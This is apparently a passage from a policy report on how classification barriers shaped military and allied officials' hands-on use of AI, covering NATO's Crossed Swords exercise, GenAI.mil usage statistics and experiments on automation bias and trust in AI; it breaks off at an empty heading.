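NATO staff got access to a frontier model much more easily when they didn't need it for classified files. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries gathered in Tallinn, Estonia, from November 2 to 6, 2026, for an exercise called Crossed Swords. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution that supports NATO, organized the exercise. Participants included cyber operators, digital forensics specialists and special operations units, according to a National Interest article by Peter Suciu that the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated as *Учения у границ России* (2026).

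NATO's Crossed Swords exercise trains people to attack computer networks as well as defend them, and to combine those attacks with physical military operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). In 2026, participants built, used and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They did this through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for giving vetted security staff access to its cyber models, which was new to the exercise. The organizers stressed that people should stay in control of the agents. The 2025 exercise, with about 240 participants, had already included some experiments with AI (Dall and Hladky, 2025, *Exercise Crossed Swords*).

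*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes NATO operators building and deploying AI agents themselves, with help from OpenAI. Such hands-on use is easier in an exercise than in ordinary work because staff can attack practice networks that hold no real secrets.

The participants' opinions of the agents afterwards are not public. News reports quote only Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's Communications and Information Agency, and Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI, which supplied the tool. Neither spoke as a participant. Browne hoped that wider use would teach the agency about "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics of AI models" (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Those lessons would be useful to a buyer, but they do not show whether a week with the agents changed any operator's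 opinion of them.

NATO's use of OpenAI's models goes beyond the exercise. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts it at up to 300 billion tokens a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that the company did not say what period this covers. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people have tried the models, because a few agents rereading large bodies of code can use a great many tokens.

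### Is classification the cause?

Access to these cyber models tests the barrier better than the cloud contracts do, because an American company was supplying allied governments, though much of the work was on ordinary software. In April 2026, a week after introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI demonstrated it to about 50 US government cyber specialists. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company was also briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By June, OpenAI said it had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

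By November, some of those agencies had results. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. Two EU cyber bodies used several companies' models to review 27 software projects, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible problems they assessed. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), the review covered source code rather than live applications.

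Allied agencies were using new American models within about seven months for material that was not secret, but some allies were still building the clouds for secret material more than three years after GPT-4's release. Foreign ownership and government purchasing rules apply in both cases, so they can't explain most of the difference. Most of it is probably due to classification and the separate data centers it requires.

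This comparison is an imperfect test. OpenAI chose cyber defenders as early customers and vetted them itself, and a small team reviewing code is easier to supply than a whole ministry. Companies also have good reason to build for the Pentagon before Australia. Allies could be getting access late because they are small customers, even if US procedure also delays American agencies by many months. Claude reached American secret networks in under five months, so classification does not always mean a wait of years.

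Some agencies may have had little interest in chatbots. In April 2024 GCHQ's chief data scientist, identified only as Adam C, called language models "a really sketchy technology for analysts who have a profound obligation to be right", according to a report in The Stack. Models have since done much of the reasoning he doubted they could do. But if senior technical staff shared his view in 2024, a slow start in Britain would be weak evidence that security rules caused the delay.

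Secrecy also biases the comparison, because American companies advertise their US approvals, while GCHQ could have had an excellent model for two years without telling anyone. The cases are not independent either. Britain, Germany and NATO all bought the same Google product, so one delay at Google could make all three look slow. If Britain published the dates when Google installed Gemini for its defense ministry and when officials approved it, outsiders could separate the time spent building the system from the time spent on security review, as they can for GPT-4 in the United States.

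## Usage figures and officials' own accounts

By the time the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce in December 2025, several hundred thousand of its people had already used chatbots at work. These were stopgaps that the military services built or bought while commercial chatbots were off limits.

### The stopgaps

The largest was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024 for unclassified work. Air Force leaders wanted an approved tool so that troops wouldn't put sensitive data into unapproved ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it in the first three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end of 2025. The Air Force never disclosed the models behind it, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini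 and Anthropic's Claude. A user who got a bad answer therefore couldn't tell whether current AI was poor at the task or the tool was running an old model.

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. The tool had an authorization to operate, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), but the Army did not think it was secure enough for personal information or, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. Reciprocity between the services had failed for one of the department's most widely used chatbots. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, still praised the tool in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), saying it "got hands on keyboard" and was "great for training".

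The Army already had CamoGPT, which a small team at its AI center began developing in the fall of 2023. The team hosts open models from Meta, Google and Mistral on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet rather than training its own. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, puts the number of users at 75,000 in August 2025. WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* had earlier reported about 4,000 daily users, citing one of the tool's engineers. Together, the figures would imply that about one user in 19 used it daily, but the true share is uncertain because the counts come from different dates.

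In May 2025 the Army launched a second chatbot service on Ask Sage, Nicolas Chaillan's commercial platform. The service was approved for IL5 and ran OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. ExecutiveGov reported that the Army planned to extend it to SIPRNet and higher networks by the end of the month. In June the Pentagon's AI office and the Army awarded Ask Sage another $10 million to open the platform to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). BigBear.ai, which has since bought Ask Sage, told Virginia Business that the platform has more than 100,000 users. That total seems to include hundreds of commercial organizations and 16,000 government teams.

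The CIA developed a tool called Osiris for intelligence analysts to use with public and commercially available material. It writes summaries with notes on their sources and answers follow-up questions. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that Osiris used several companies' models, but he would not name them or say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. By April 2025 the CIA had put generative AI tools on its top-secret systems, according to The Washington Times (2025). The hypothetical analyst of 2023 could therefore have had help with foreign newspapers by 2024, and possibly with her forty classified reports by 2025.

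Space Force acquisition staff spent two weeks experimenting with NIPRGPT and wrote about it in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). It produced useful code for automating their tasks, but their other systems couldn't connect to it, so they corrected the code by hand in programs such as WordPad, a basic text editor. They still called the hands-on experience invaluable.

The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, months earlier than it had planned. Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something it could buy, and GenAI.mil had just opened. Users had three weeks to move their files, with no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Anyone who had spent a year building a workspace there had to rebuild it elsewhere.

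### From 80,000 users to 1.7 million

In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. Mazol said about 500,000 of them seemed to be using generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

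By these figures, the share of the workforce that had used generative AI at work rose from under 3% to 57%. Near-daily users made up 17% of the workforce, or 29% of those who had tried the portal. The other 1.3 million people had not used it nine months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in.

The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also gave that number but dated it to December 2025, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By that December, 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. The number also matches the Air Force's count for NIPRGPT's first three months, so officials may be repeating an old figure for a single tool. Or 80,000 may be the number of people active at one time, in which case officials are comparing active users at the start with everyone who had ever logged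 in at the end. The number of people who had ever used each tool rose about 2.4-fold from NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil, not the 21-fold that Mazol's figures imply. Both totals include some of the same people, because the Air Force sent NIPRGPT's users to GenAI.mil when it closed NIPRGPT.

Officials released the later totals one at a time. The totals appear in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), and articles by several other reporters, including Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

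| Reported in 2026 | Count | Description | Share of 3 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | 37% | DefenseScoop |
| May 22 | 1.3 million | Users | 43% | CDO Magazine |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | 50% | DefenseScoop |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Almost 57% | Kelley |
| September 23 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" the portal | 57% | Harper |
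| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | More than 67% | Graham |

Most of these figures are counts of people who have ever used the portal. The Department of War likewise writes that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" it. Someone who clicked on the pop-up in December, made one request and never came back is still counted as a user in September. Such a count can never fall, and it is a poor measure of enthusiasm when the defense secretary has ordered people to log in and the Navy has made the portal mandatory for its users.

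Michael's claim that 1.5 million people use AI "every day" is almost certainly wrong. Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine had reported just over 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users over five and a half months. That is about 44 prompts per user, or two a week.

Mazol's figure of 500,000 is more believable, but given the number of prompts, it should probably be read cautiously too. Half a million people sending one prompt every working day would have accounted for nearly all the traffic up to late May, leaving almost none for the other 800,000. Either near-daily use became much more common over the summer, or many of these "power users" send very few prompts. Mazol didn't say how much someone had to use AI in a day to be counted.

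The last two rows of the table cannot both be right, because a portal can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Officials had been giving the 1.7 million figure since early July, so it was probably out of date by September. The addition of ChatGPT on August 31 may also have brought in many new users. Alternatively, the weekly figure might count visits or accounts instead of people. The Pentagon could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the number of weekly users under one fixed definition.

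All these totals come from the people who run the program or their superiors, who have an interest in showing that staff want it. In June, when Michael gave the 1.5 million figure, the Pentagon was asking Congress for close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. This is a reason to prefer the prompt totals, which are harder to misdescribe, to a remark made at a conference, though it doesn't mean officials invented the numbers.

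### Maven and the classified networks

No comparable user count is public for SIPRNet or JWICS. GenAI.mil was not yet available on either network when Mazol spoke, and Comanse doesn't divide CamoGPT's 75,000 users between the tool's secret and unclassified versions. The CIA has not said how many people use its top-secret tools.

The nearest substitute is Palantir's Maven. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The September figure is a little over 3% of the department's workforce. It has probably grown since, because the Marine Corps expanded its licensing on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

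A Maven account is weaker evidence of hands-on use of a frontier model than a GenAI.mil account, because an officer can spend all day in Maven looking at ship positions without asking a language model anything. It is also unclear how many of the 100,000 use Maven mainly on a classified network.

The large usage figures mostly reflect office work. Michael said in June that he was describing "the average employee", not "the warfighters in Central Command". *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with how OpenAI's customers use its products, who said that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. GenAI.mil can therefore be used for much of the department's work, but its 1.7 million users could include an intelligence analyst who has used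 it only once, to draft a performance review on an unclassified computer.

Approval alone may not raise classified use to the level of unclassified use. Mazol called the secure computing power that classified work needs one of the department's biggest challenges. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said he was worried about capacity in general and wanted staff to use models no larger than the job requires.

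### First reactions to GenAI.mil

A little over a week after the portal opened, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* collected sharply divided views from service members and officials, most of them anonymous. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had given him, perhaps the best. Another defense official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT.

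These two opinions are compatible because the Army official was praising the model, whose answers read more like natural language than those of earlier tools, while the defense official was talking about what the platform let people do. The capability gap had narrowed for models, but it had widened for features for at least some former NIPRGPT users.

An infantry corporal who had used only public chatbots used Gemini to help write standing procedures for his company. Its output included points he hadn't considered, and his superiors praised the result, though he warned that everything needs checking. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable drafts that lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit refused to use the portal until someone told him exactly which tasks it was for.

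He had a point about guidance, because the Pentagon offered no formal training at first. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for a course, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. One official objected that Gemini drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn the setting off, but a beginner wouldn't know to look for it, so some people may have formed a low opinion of the model because of it.

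### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

By September 2026 GenAI.mil had three companies' models, but some users still found it far behind what they had at home. One official, who paid for a personal Claude account, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no API (a connection that lets other programs use the model) and no way to build agents or use the model inside an email inbox.

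The twelvefold difference is one official's estimate. Nobody timed the tasks, and the official did not describe them. The list of missing features is better evidence, because it explains how a gap that large could arise even between equally good models. Suppose forty offices email a budget officer to ask for the same kind of figure. A model connected to her inbox and files could find the messages, look up each number and draft forty replies for her to check. With only a chat window, she spends most of her time copying in each message and the relevant part of the spreadsheet, then pasting each answer back.

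The official's complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the Department of War's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. In July, a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official and the department probably mean different things by "agent". Many of the portal's agents may be assistants with saved instructions for one task, whereas the official seems to have wanted agents that can work inside other programs, which usually requires an API. Part of the difference may also come from the model, since Claude was never added to GenAI.mil.

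Another official at the same conference had told subordinates not to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning". An order like this helps in finding out what staff think of AI, because the reluctant have to try it too. But staff who know their boss is keen may not admit the tool was no help. Such orders also raise usage figures without showing that anyone would choose to use the portal.

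Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both". He was not a neutral witness, because he was defending the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic while the two were in court over it. He cited no survey and did not give a number of users. He also said that all of Maven's work had moved off Claude months earlier, so users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, and would likely prefer the newer model whichever company made it. His remark is slight evidence that the replacement went smoothly, but almost no evidence about which company's current model is better.

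### Private and unapproved use

Michael also said the portal grew rapidly because staff were already using AI in their private lives, "so they knew what it could do. It just wasn't available at work." His account is evidence against the idea that security barriers left officials ignorant of AI. More than a million people tried GenAI.mil in its first two months, which fits his account, although the pop-ups and Hegseth's order would also explain much of that use.

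He was generalizing about a very large workforce. Some of the troops DefenseScoop interviewed had used only public chatbots before, and others had never meaningfully used a language model. The reservist said that three years after ChatGPT came out, some of his colleagues had little or no experience with generative AI.

The same interviews contain some evidence of unapproved use. Sources said personnel had already been using commercial models for award packages, emails, memos, performance reviews and written orders, and one official worried that this had caused spillage. A performance review names a person and often describes what the unit does, so at least some of this text probably did not belong on a public website. These accounts support the critics who said bans would push staff to unapproved tools, but they don't show how often that happened or whether it became less common once people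 had NIPRGPT. Some of the use may also have been within the rules, which varied between services.

Even extensive practice at home was no substitute for trying a model on classified work. Mulchandani said that CIA analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from", a requirement that doesn't arise when someone plans a holiday with a chatbot. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals pieces and slips in others from a different puzzle. A model that works very well at home could still treat a planted report as genuine, and someone who had used it only there would have had no chance to notice this weakness.

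Home use can also make a model seem less capable than it would be at the office. An analyst who asks a public chatbot about a foreign brigade may get a vague answer because little about it is public. The same model might do very well if given forty secret reports on the brigade.

Private experience probably also varied by age and rank. The infantry corporal thought that his younger peers took to GenAI.mil more readily than their older leaders, whom he compared to teachers who forbid students to cite Wikipedia. One corporal's impression is weak evidence, but if he is right, the people with the least private experience were often the ones who approve systems and decide what to buy.

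## Surveys and experiments on how experience changes judgments of AI

Security barriers would distort officials' judgment of AI only if using AI changes how people judge it. There are several rival predictions about what that change would be.

People who have never used AI may underrate it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to dangers that AI creates. The argument is mainly about capacity, but it also applies to judgment if officials without a strong model don't notice how strong such models are, and so don't realize they are behind. Adoption has sped up since that paper, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that use was still concentrated in a handful of large agencies. If non-users do underrate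 AI, the mistake should be most common in smaller agencies.

Another prediction is that a little use makes people overrate AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot write three good memos may not yet have caught it inventing a source. With longer use, people might learn where the tool fails and rely on it about as much as they should, or they might get used to it and stop checking its output. Use might also change nobody's mind, and users might differ from non-users only because they were different to begin with.

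"Underrating AI" can refer to an official's trust in a particular tool, estimate of what AI in general can do, or view on policy, such as whether the military should buy AI weapons. These can change separately. For example, an analyst who finds a false citation may trust her chatbot less, yet raise her estimate of AI because the same chatbot wrote working code, and keep the same view on regulation. Most of the research measures trust or policy views, but the worry about closed networks is mostly about officials' estimates of what AI can do.

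To distinguish between the predictions, researchers could recruit several hundred officials who have not used a current model, give a randomly chosen half access, and question everyone beforehand, a week or two after access begins, and six months later. They could measure trust by giving the officials advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. They could test the officials' estimates of AI's abilities by asking which tasks a model will complete and then running the tasks. If non-users underrate AI, their forecasts will be too low. If a little use misleads people, new users' forecasts will be too high after a week or two, and if long use corrects them, the errors will shrink by the sixth month. Researchers need to check the officials' judgments against correct answers because a survey showing only that users think more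 highly of AI can't establish which group is mistaken.

### Friend or foe

The most-cited experiment on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), examined automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have prevailed. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. The experiment tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

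Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had supposedly undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

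Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined experience (programming, and using applications they recognized as AI), familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) and knowledge, which was measured with a two-question quiz. Only 25 people got both questions right. The table shows how often people changed their answer after hearing from the AI, according to a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant.

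| Background in AI | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with no background in AI changed their answer in one round in five. Reliance rose to one round in four among people with a little background, then fell to about one in six among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident because they don't know enough to see what they are missing. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are confident in it without knowing how it fails, and those who know a lot have learned when to check.

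The differences are larger than they look because the AI contradicted people's first answers in only about half the rounds. It was designed to be right about half the time, so this rate didn't depend on a person's skill at the task. If people changed their answers only when the AI disagreed with them, those with no background did so in about 40% of disagreements and those at the peak in about 50%.

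The evidence that reliance on the AI falls among the most experienced people is weaker than the evidence that it first rises with experience. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients for the combined score give 16% only at a perfect score of 1, and nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9 they give about 19%, so the most experienced people in the study relied on the AI about as much as those with no background. It is also unclear what level of background is riskiest. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but the raw averages, which also rise and then fall, peak near the sample's mean of 0.22.

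A bigger difficulty is that the share of answers people changed doesn't show whether the changes were right. A novice who distrusts machines and an expert who checks them carefully could both change 19% of their answers, the novice at random and the expert mostly for the better. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn report how accurately people used the AI's advice. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, people with the least AI background used it accurately only around 50% of the time, no better than chance, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that experience improves calibration, though it comes from only part of the sample.

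Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. An analyst who has followed the same army for ten years may therefore resist a model's suggestions because she trusts her own judgment, whatever she thinks of AI.

Worthless advice also sways people in tasks that don't involve pictures of aircraft. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people decided whether to use force and then received random advice from a robot. The paper reports that accuracy fell by about 20% in both. People were less willing to change their minds when they had identified someone as a civilian ally than when they had identified an enemy, so they did not follow the robot blindly.

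### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. About 45% of the cadets invited from a compulsory course took part, for a small amount of extra credit.

In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0%. In only those easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

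Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. The published counts do not support this. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, about as many as there would be if it included every easier round with an AI adviser (236 cadets, five rounds each, an AI in four rounds out of nine). The AI would have been right in around 258 of them. But they count 229 refusals of correct advice, which would mean the cadets turned down almost nine out of ten good recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If so, the experiment reveals little about algorithm aversion in either group.

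The cadets had more experience with AI than the public, with average background scores of 0.41 and 0.25, but something else about them probably matters more to their resistance to bad advice. When Kahn and colleagues put background, practice accuracy, age, sex and attitudes into one model, being a cadet predicted who would resist bad advice and AI background did not. The model could only detect a steady rise or fall with background, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the original study. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and future officers may take such a task more seriously. The public sample answered in 2022 and came from nine countries, so the two groups differ in date and nationality as well as in training.

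The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers labeled well-tested as for those labeled still in testing, while the young adults in the public sample hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor. Relying on the label is sensible if it is informative, but in this experiment the computer assigned right and wrong advice at random to both kinds of adviser, so the official assurance the cadets trusted had nothing to do with accuracy. An analyst could make the same mistake with a chatbot on a classified network by treating its authorization to operate as a sign that its answers are right.

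The cadets are also unlike most of the workforce. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed what training could achieve.

### When enthusiasts choose to use AI

Horowitz and Kahn measured the experience with AI that people already had, rather than giving them any. People who have sought out AI differ from those who haven't, so differences in their judgments may not be caused by the experience itself. The same problem affects a study of policy views that is often cited as evidence that using AI makes people more favorable to it.

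*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 on whether they supported self-driving cars, robotic surgery, automated cyber defense and autonomous weapons. The 2020 survey also scored familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on use at home or work, use of recommendations from services like Netflix, and factual knowledge. High familiarity was associated with 9% more support for self-driving cars than low familiarity, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defense. The full score showed no such association with support for autonomous weapons. Only 46 of the 1,000 respondents in 2020 scored 4 or 5.

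According to the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt", but the evidence for contempt is weaker. People were generally more willing to support self-driving cars and robotic surgery for society than to use them personally. This suggests caution, but does not show that familiarity caused it. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that people resist automation of tasks they are used to doing themselves. Drivers were slightly less keen on self-driving cars than people without a license, but the survey included only 123 non-drivers and the difference could easily be due to chance. The idea is still worth testing on intelligence analysts, who have spent their careers doing tasks that a model might do for them.

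Use and approval of AI can be linked even when use has no effect on approval. Suppose an agency opens a chatbot to all 1,000 of its staff. Half are enthusiasts who already rate AI's usefulness at 8 out of 10, and half are sceptics who rate it at 4. Most of the enthusiasts try the chatbot, most of the sceptics don't, and nobody changes their rating.

| | Rating | Use the chatbot | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
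| Enthusiasts | 8 | 400 people | 100 people |
| Sceptics | 4 | 100 people | 400 people |
| Average rating | | 7.2 | 4.8 |

A survey would find that users rate AI 2.4 points higher than non-users, but this gap would not show that using the chatbot raised their ratings. If the chatbot disappointed users and lowered each rating by one point, users would still average 6.2, which is 1.4 points above non-users. An agency that misread this remaining gap might push the chatbot on everyone to raise enthusiasm, which would actually lower it.

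Long-term use strengthens the illusion that experience makes people more positive about AI. If all 100 sceptical users give up after a month, only enthusiasts remain, so experienced users will have a higher average opinion of AI than new users even though nobody has become more positive.

Surveying the same people before and after they use the chatbot would catch both errors. If a lottery decided who got access, the two groups would start with the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, so any later difference between them would come from the chatbot. An order that everyone use the tool, like the one that came with GenAI.mil, is a partial substitute for a lottery if someone surveys the staff beforehand.

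The results in *Adopting AI* look a lot like self-selection. People's reported use of AI was linked to their support for it, but their answers to the knowledge questions were not. If contact with AI taught people to value it, one might expect those who understood it best to be more supportive too. Another explanation, from Horowitz and colleagues, is that the knowledge questions were too hard to distinguish people who knew more from those who knew less, and both explanations could be true.

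Self-selection could also produce the rise and fall in the aircraft experiment. People who ignore technology, people who like gadgets and professional programmers probably differ in how they treat advice from a machine. The curve may reflect differences between these groups rather than how one person changes with continued use of AI. It fits the prediction that light users rely on AI too much, but it can't establish that light use is the cause.

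If light use is the reason, however, a rushed rollout would be risky. When an agency keeps chatbots out for three years and then gives everyone access to one, most of its staff become beginners in the same month.

### Officers and intelligence analysts

Surveys of serving officers avoid generalizing from the public, but they have mostly asked about AI systems the officers had only read about. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services draw their generals and admirals from this group.

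Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, a conjoint experiment like this one can measure how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

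Civilian deaths affected trust the most by far. The highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.10 compared with none. Whether an adversary such as China also had the technology made no clear difference.

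These officers did not defer to machines automatically. But the survey measured what they want from an AI system, not how using one would change their opinion. Reading a description of a system is more like getting a briefing than using it. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which suggests that months of practice would make little difference to some people. Lushenko acknowledges that a one-time survey cannot show how trust changes as AI matures.

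Officers' trust in an AI system is also a poor guide to whether they will approve its use. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called it a serious problem that officers can support using systems they don't trust. In *Trust but verify*, a commentary published a few months later, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. An officer might approve a system anyway because a superior wants it or because it seems better than the alternative. So an agency can't infer from its purchases that its people think well of AI, and hands-on use could lower their trust in a tool without changing whether they support buying it.

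Research on AI in intelligence work deals more with how findings are presented than with hands-on use. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), studied how British analysts should explain AI-assisted findings to senior officials. According to techUK (2024), one conclusion was that decision-makers were more willing to trust such findings when sources that didn't involve AI backed them up. The decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly said that officials would need a basic understanding of AI before relying on it for important decisions.

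Asking for a second source is good practice, but officials who believe a model only when a human source agrees will ignore it when it finds something no human has noticed, which is when it would be most valuable. The decision-makers in the CETaS report were consumers of AI-assisted intelligence. They see a finished judgment and may never question the model themselves, so giving analysts better tools would not by itself give these officials any experience with it.

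People's beliefs about how a result was produced can affect how they judge it. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment by Whyte, who gave military professionals and workshop participants a scenario about a cyber conflict. They showed algorithm aversion unless they thought humans were in the loop, even though the information was the same. The same review describes a study by Pedersen and Jansen in which intelligence students and professionals gave secret information more weight than public information. That effect disappeared on simpler problems, and a separate study by Mandel and colleagues did not find it among professional analysts who saw only descriptions of the information. If the effect holds for difficult work, a chatbot's answer might seem more convincing on a top-secret network than the same answer on a laptop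 at home.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and repeat their mistakes in their own reports. The warning is plausible because fluent prose is normally a sign that the writer knows the subject, but it isn't when the writer is a language model. However, the warning is based on argument rather than on measurements of how often analysts are fooled.

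*Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) studied people outside government who use a language model to help analyze material such as interviews, which is fairly similar to reading intelligence reports. Most of them judged the output by whether it seemed meaningful and of good quality, without examining the model's reasoning. Only those familiar with the limits of language models valued detailed explanations, and even they preferred to go back to the data. When analysts doubted the system, they often ignored or underused its results. This fits the prediction that experienced users check more, but people who already liked to check sources may also have been more likely to learn what the models get wrong.

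### War games with experts and language models

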